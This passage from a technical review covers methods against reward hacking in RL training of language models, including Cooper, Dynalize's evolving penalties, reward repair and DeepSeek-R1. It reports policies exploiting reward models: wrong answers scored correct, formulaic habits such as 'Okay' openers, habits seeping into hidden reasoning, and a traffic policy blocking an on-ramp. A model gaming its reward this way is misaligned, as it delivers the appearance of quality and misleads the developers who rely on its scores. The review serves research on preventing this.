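where C is the original model's coverage figure. With β = 1 and C = 6, 25 rounds bring the policy within 0.1 points of the maximum. For most prompts, every policy along the way gives a best response at least half as often as the original model did.

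The "close enough" condition is demanding, since in this example each round's policy must be within about a millionth of a nat of that round's optimum. Huang and colleagues note that developers commonly take only one to four gradient steps before moving on, and often leave out the penalty.

The theory also ties the clipping interval to the penalty. For rewards between −R and R, the interval runs from e^(−2R/β) to e^(2R/β), so a stronger penalty means tighter clipping. With R = 1, the usual interval of about 0.8 to 1.2 corresponds to β = 10, which is 250 times DeepSeekMath's value. The comparison is loose, because the theory clips the ratio for a whole response and GRPO clips each token's ratio, but it suggests that current systems rely much less on the penalty than the theory does.

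Huang and colleagues find reference resets already in use in the training of DeepSeek's and Kimi's models and in ProRL. ProRL's developers reset the reference policy because the KL penalty had come to dominate the loss and was slowing learning.

The theorem assumes one fixed reward and counts whatever scores highest as the best response, which is a serious limitation when the reward is learned. If the reward model gives a worthless response the highest score, the theorem guarantees that the policy will converge on it. Resets solve an optimisation problem, but they make overoptimisation easier unless the reward improves at the same time.

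### Cooper and a reward model that changes at every step

In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) updated the reward model at every training step instead of once per round. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 mathematics problems. The 1.5-billion-parameter reward model received the correct answer alongside each response.

At each step, the system does the following:

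1. The policy writes 16 responses to each problem, the reward model scores them, and GRPO updates the policy.
2. A rule-based checker identifies correct responses, and the system picks one at random.
3. Another language model rewrites that response so that it reaches a wrong answer, which the checker confirms.
4. The reward model trains on the pair with the Bradley-Terry loss.

If a problem yields no usable pair, the reward model skips it.

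The checker often rejects correct answers that are in an unexpected format. In a preliminary test, it accepted only 345 of 549 correct answers. But it accepted only 15 wrong ones, so an answer that passes is almost certainly right. Cooper therefore uses the checker to choose good examples and the reward model to score all other responses.

| Reward | Qwen, MATH500 | Qwen, five tests | Llama, MATH500 | Llama, five tests |
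|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.63% | 54.57% | 29.58% | 38.50% |
| Rule-based checker | 57.55% | 57.48% | 34.20% | 42.19% |
| Fixed reward model | 29.70% | 29.17% | 20.70% | 24.80% |
| Cooper | 58.05% | 58.02% | 34.88% | 42.69% |

(For Qwen, the paper prints averages of 54.93% before training and 38.91% with the fixed reward model. These do not match its individual scores, so the table gives the averages of those scores.)

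With the fixed reward model, accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, reached 58% and then dropped below 52% at around step 120. At the same time, the average training reward jumped to nearly 1, the maximum. The policy had learned to produce responses that the reward model scored as correct whether or not they were. Under Cooper, the average reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept rising.

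This is strong evidence that updating the reward model can prevent a collapse, but the evidence that it produces a better policy is much weaker. Cooper beat the rule-based checker by only about half a percentage point on average. The policy trained on the fixed reward model had also reached about 58% before it collapsed, so stopping its training early might have worked just as well. Hong and colleagues also didn't test a stronger KL penalty. They set β to 0.001, and their published algorithm resets the reference policy at every step, so the penalty has no gradient on the first update after each reset.

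It is also unclear why the updates worked. The reward model's accuracy on a separate test was 89.4% before policy training and stayed close to 89.7% throughout, so by this measure it barely improved. Perhaps the constant small changes kept any one exploit from earning high reward long enough for the policy to learn it, or perhaps the new pairs corrected errors that the test didn't cover. The second explanation is less convincing because the wrong answers in those pairs came from deliberate rewriting rather than from the policy's own exploits.

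Cooper needs a nearly infallible source of good examples. A preference reward model for essays or advice has no such source, and people cannot label new pairs at every step.

### Penalties that evolve during training

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, leave the reward model alone and correct its scores from outside. Their method, Dynalize, has a language model look for exploits during training and write a penalty for each one. The policy's reward becomes

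r_t(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ × (number of active penalties that apply to y), with λ = 0.5

Every five training steps, the language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores and a note of which ones scored above their group's average, since training reinforces those. It looks for an undesirable behavior that appears in responses to at least two prompts, and can add one penalty at a time. A smaller model then checks every new response against all active penalties. The system drops a penalty once none of the sampled responses trigger it. The search for exploits runs in the background, so it doesn't delay training.

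Baldo and colleagues tested this on clinical counselling and short stories, using a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model and reward models trained on human preferences. They estimated true quality with external benchmarks, MindEval for counselling and EQ-Bench for stories.

| Task and reward | Best checkpoint | Average, steps 150–200 | Step 200 | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
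| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

Without penalties, the reward model's score kept rising while quality fell. For stories, its score ended 1.26 points higher than with penalties. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap implies a 78% chance that people would prefer the unpenalised story, but the benchmark ranked the penalised policy higher. The penalties slowed the decline but did not stop it, since both penalised policies also finished slightly below their best checkpoint.

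The exploits were mostly habits that would be harmless in a single response. By the end of unpenalised training, about 60% of counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. More than 90% of the counselling replies showed at least one of the habits Dynalize had identified. Some habits spread to the model's private reasoning, which the reward model never scored. In story writing, the share of reasoning that mentioned the prompts' source, an online forum, rose from 1% to 59%.

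All of these runs combined DPPO's limit on each update with a KL term. As in DPPO's own experiment with a learned reward, limiting each update did not stop the policy from exploiting the reward.

A penalty has little effect once a habit is nearly universal, because the update compares each response with others to the same prompt. If all 16 responses in a group begin with "Okay", each loses 0.5 points, the group mean also falls by 0.5, and the penalty cancels out. When 60% of responses have the habit, nearly every group is mixed, and the penalty lowers the advantage of the offending responses by 0.2 and raises that of the others by 0.3. When 99% have it, 85% of groups contain no alternative to reinforce. Here too, a slower policy leaves more time for a correction.

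The gains may come partly from overlap between what the benchmarks measure and what the penalties target. For counselling, the largest gain over unpenalised training was on a scale that rates whether replies are natural and free of formulaic phrases, which is close to what the penalties target. But the penalised policy also scored higher on the other four scales, including clinical accuracy and ethical conduct.

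Baldo and colleagues also tried longer interactions, in which the policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient. They thought the reward model might detect repetition when given the policy's earlier replies. The policy still exploited the reward model in much the same way, and the penalties again kept quality high.

### Outdated scores and shared errors

When the reward changes during training, stored responses may have scores from an earlier version of the reward. Developers have to rescore them, because importance weights correct only for changes in the policy.

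Scoring a group with two versions of the reward model can give equally good responses different advantages. Suppose a retrained reward model scores every response 3 points lower, which doesn't change its predictions of which responses people prefer. If the system scores each response as soon as it is finished, and the new model replaces the old one partway through the group, four equally good responses might receive 5, 5, 2 and 2. The group mean is 3.5, so the early responses get an advantage of +1.5 and the late ones −1.5. Short responses usually finish first, so the policy would learn to write shorter responses. Scoring the whole group with one version of the reward model avoids the problem.

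Dynalize generates responses while the policy trains and discards those from policies more than eight steps old. Because penalties can change every five steps, some updates probably use responses scored with outdated penalties. This matters less than it would if the reward model were replaced, because a single penalty changes a score by only 0.5.

Errors that the policy and the reward model share are harder to fix, because retraining corrects a mistake only if the new data reveal it. Cooper's checker rejects more than a third of correct answers, mostly because of their format. These answers never become good examples, so the reward model could learn to favour the formats that the checker recognises. The policy would then write in those formats, the checker would accept more of its answers, and both networks would appear to improve. This shared error is fairly harmless, since the answers are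 still correct. With preference labels, the same loop could reinforce a bias towards confident or flattering answers.

Dynalize has a similar limitation, because it can penalise only what its language model flags as undesirable. If the reward model and that language model both score a habit too highly, nothing in the system penalises it. The best protection is a judgment that neither network has influenced, such as occasional ratings by people who haven't seen the earlier output.

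### Reusing a learned reward on a new policy

A reward model trained alongside one policy only has to be accurate on the responses that policy currently produces. It may misjudge a new policy's responses, which can differ because the new policy starts from an earlier stage or happens to explore differently. Iterative GRPO reduces this risk by replaying old data, but that data makes up only 10% of the training mix. If it were split evenly among earlier rounds, each of the first four rounds would supply just 2.5% of the training data in the fifth.

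Evolving penalties make this problem worse. Dynalize removes a penalty when its policy stops triggering it, so the final set lacks penalties for some of the habits that the policy gave up during training. A new policy trained with only that final set could develop those habits. Because the penalties reflect one policy's recent behaviour, whoever writes them would have to keep monitoring the new policy as it trains.

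Baldo and colleagues tested whether a permanent correction would hold. They built about 15,000 comparisons from the first counselling run, each pairing a high-scoring response free of the listed habits with one that had at least one of them. They added these to the original set of about 30,000, trained a new reward model on the combined data and trained a policy against it. Quality again rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept climbing, and most of the exploits were new. The standard test, accuracy at predicting held-out preferences, did not reveal the problem because the two reward models scored almost the same, at 78.5% and 78.6%.

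They conclude that a policy will probably always find another way to exploit a corrected reward model. A single retraining is weak evidence for such a general claim. In the four-round experiments by Wolf and colleagues, overoptimisation shrank with each round but never disappeared.

Results from control tasks are more encouraging. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, started from a flawed reward that a person had written and learned a correction g from comparisons:

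repaired reward = written reward + g

In a traffic simulation, for example, the written reward was the average speed of all cars on a highway. The policy maximised it by blocking the on-ramp so no slower cars could join. In each round, the method trains a policy on the current reward, compares its behaviour with that of a safe but mediocre reference policy, and refits g to all the comparisons so far.

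g can usually fix a wrong ranking in two ways. If the written reward gives A 6 points and B 4, but the comparison favours B, g can lower A's score or raise B's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues discourage raising B's score by penalising any correction to the preferred behaviour. B often comes from the mediocre reference policy, so raising its score would teach the new policy to imitate its mistakes. They also penalise changing scores in pairs that the written reward already ranks correctly. Without these penalties, the repaired rewards worked less well and less consistently in all four test environments. The approach fits the finding of Shang and colleagues that the most harmful errors are bad responses scored too high.

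The repaired rewards could reliably train new policies from different random starts. When training ran longer than it had during the repair process, performance stayed the same or improved in the traffic and pandemic simulations, but eventually got worse in a simulation of insulin treatment. A reward that can train new policies from different random starts may therefore still fail under longer optimisation, so developers have to test for both.

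The results may differ from those of the counselling experiment because the tasks differ. A traffic simulation offers a limited number of ways to cheat, which a few corrections may cover, while free text offers far more. The comparisons in the control tasks also came from the true reward, with some random noise, so their labels contained no systematic mistakes for a policy to learn.

### Limits on changes to the reward

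Most of the limits discussed so far apply to the policy. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (Chen, Zou and colleagues, 2025) limits the reward instead. The paper studies inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. The system alternates between training a policy on the current reward and adjusting the reward so that the expert's behaviour scores better than the policy's.

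They measure progress by ℓ, the average log-probability that the trained policy assigns to the expert's actions. A new reward changes the optimal policy, so ℓ is hard to predict before retraining. Chen and colleagues use an estimate ℓ_old that keeps the old policy fixed, and prove that

ℓ(new reward) ≥ ℓ_old(new reward) − C · max | r_new − r_old |

As with TRPO's bound, any new reward that raises the right-hand side above its current value must improve the match with the expert. This holds only if the policy is optimal for each reward.

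With two possible actions, a discount rate of 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, the constant C is about 1.1 billion, which allows almost no change. The practical algorithm, PIRO, replaces C with an adjustable coefficient that grows when the reward changes by more than a target amount and shrinks when it changes by less. An early version of PPO used the same scheme to control changes in the policy.

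Averaged over five runs, PIRO beat the best rival method on eight of nine simulated control tasks, and its learning curves were generally steadier. This supports limiting how much the reward itself changes, at least when the data are expert demonstrations. Chen and colleagues leave language models to future work.

For a reward model trained on comparisons, their measure would need to change to limit shifts in the score gaps between responses to the same prompt. If the scores of two responses go from 5 and 4 to 2 and 1, the largest change is 3 points, but the predicted choice stays the same. If they go from 5 and 4 to 4 and 5, the largest change is only 1 point, but the ranking reverses.

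A slowly changing reward also takes longer to correct. If a reward model overrates an exploit by 5 points and each update can reduce the error by at most 0.1, the correction takes at least 50 updates. Meanwhile, the policy keeps learning the exploit, unless its own updates are even slower. Limiting how much the reward can change per update therefore works best when errors are small and labels are noisy, and worst when someone has just discovered a serious flaw.

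### DeepSeek-R1 and the late use of preferences

DeepSeek later moved away from retraining reward models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models trained with GRPO without a neural reward model to score either final answers or individual steps on reasoning tasks. The developers had seen policies exploit such reward models in large-scale training. They also said that retraining a reward model takes a lot of computation and complicates the training process.

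The first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, learned only from rules that checked its answers and their format. Over 10,400 training steps, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The developers replaced the reference policy with the current one every 400 steps, so the KL penalty did not firmly limit how far the policy could drift over the whole run. Such drift is much less risky with a rule-based checker than with a learned reward.

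The second model, DeepSeek-R1, was also trained with very loose clipping. Its first reinforcement-learning stage used a clip width of 10 instead of the usual 0.2, so an update could raise a token's probability elevenfold before clipping removed the gradient. The lower limit, 1 − 10 = −9, could never apply because probability ratios are always positive. The developers report that a smaller width removed the gradients of too many tokens and hurt performance, while a larger one could make training unstable.

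DeepSeek-R1 needed learned rewards for general requests because rules cannot measure whether a reply is helpful or safe. Its second reinforcement-learning stage lasted 1,700 steps, and preference rewards were used only in the last 400. The developers kept this period short because they found that more steps with such rewards could lead to reward hacking. At 512 responses per step, those 400 steps produced about 205,000 responses, as many as Llama 2's longest PPO runs, but only some of DeepSeek-R1's responses received preference rewards.

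The developers also tried to remove weaknesses from the reward model beforehand. They trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs that an earlier DeepSeek model had judged four times each, with the responses in random order. They kept only pairs with a clear difference in quality, and balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected responses so that the model would not learn to treat length as a sign of quality. During policy training, this reward model scored only the final summary of each response, which reduced its influence on the reasoning. A separate safety model scored the entire response.

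This arrangement trains the policy only briefly against the learned reward instead of repeatedly correcting that reward. It suits a model that can learn most of its skills from checkable tasks and needs preferences mainly for tone, usefulness and safety. A model that writes stories or counsels patients cannot be trained for long on reliable rewards, so its developers still have to choose between stopping early and correcting the learned reward as the policy changes.
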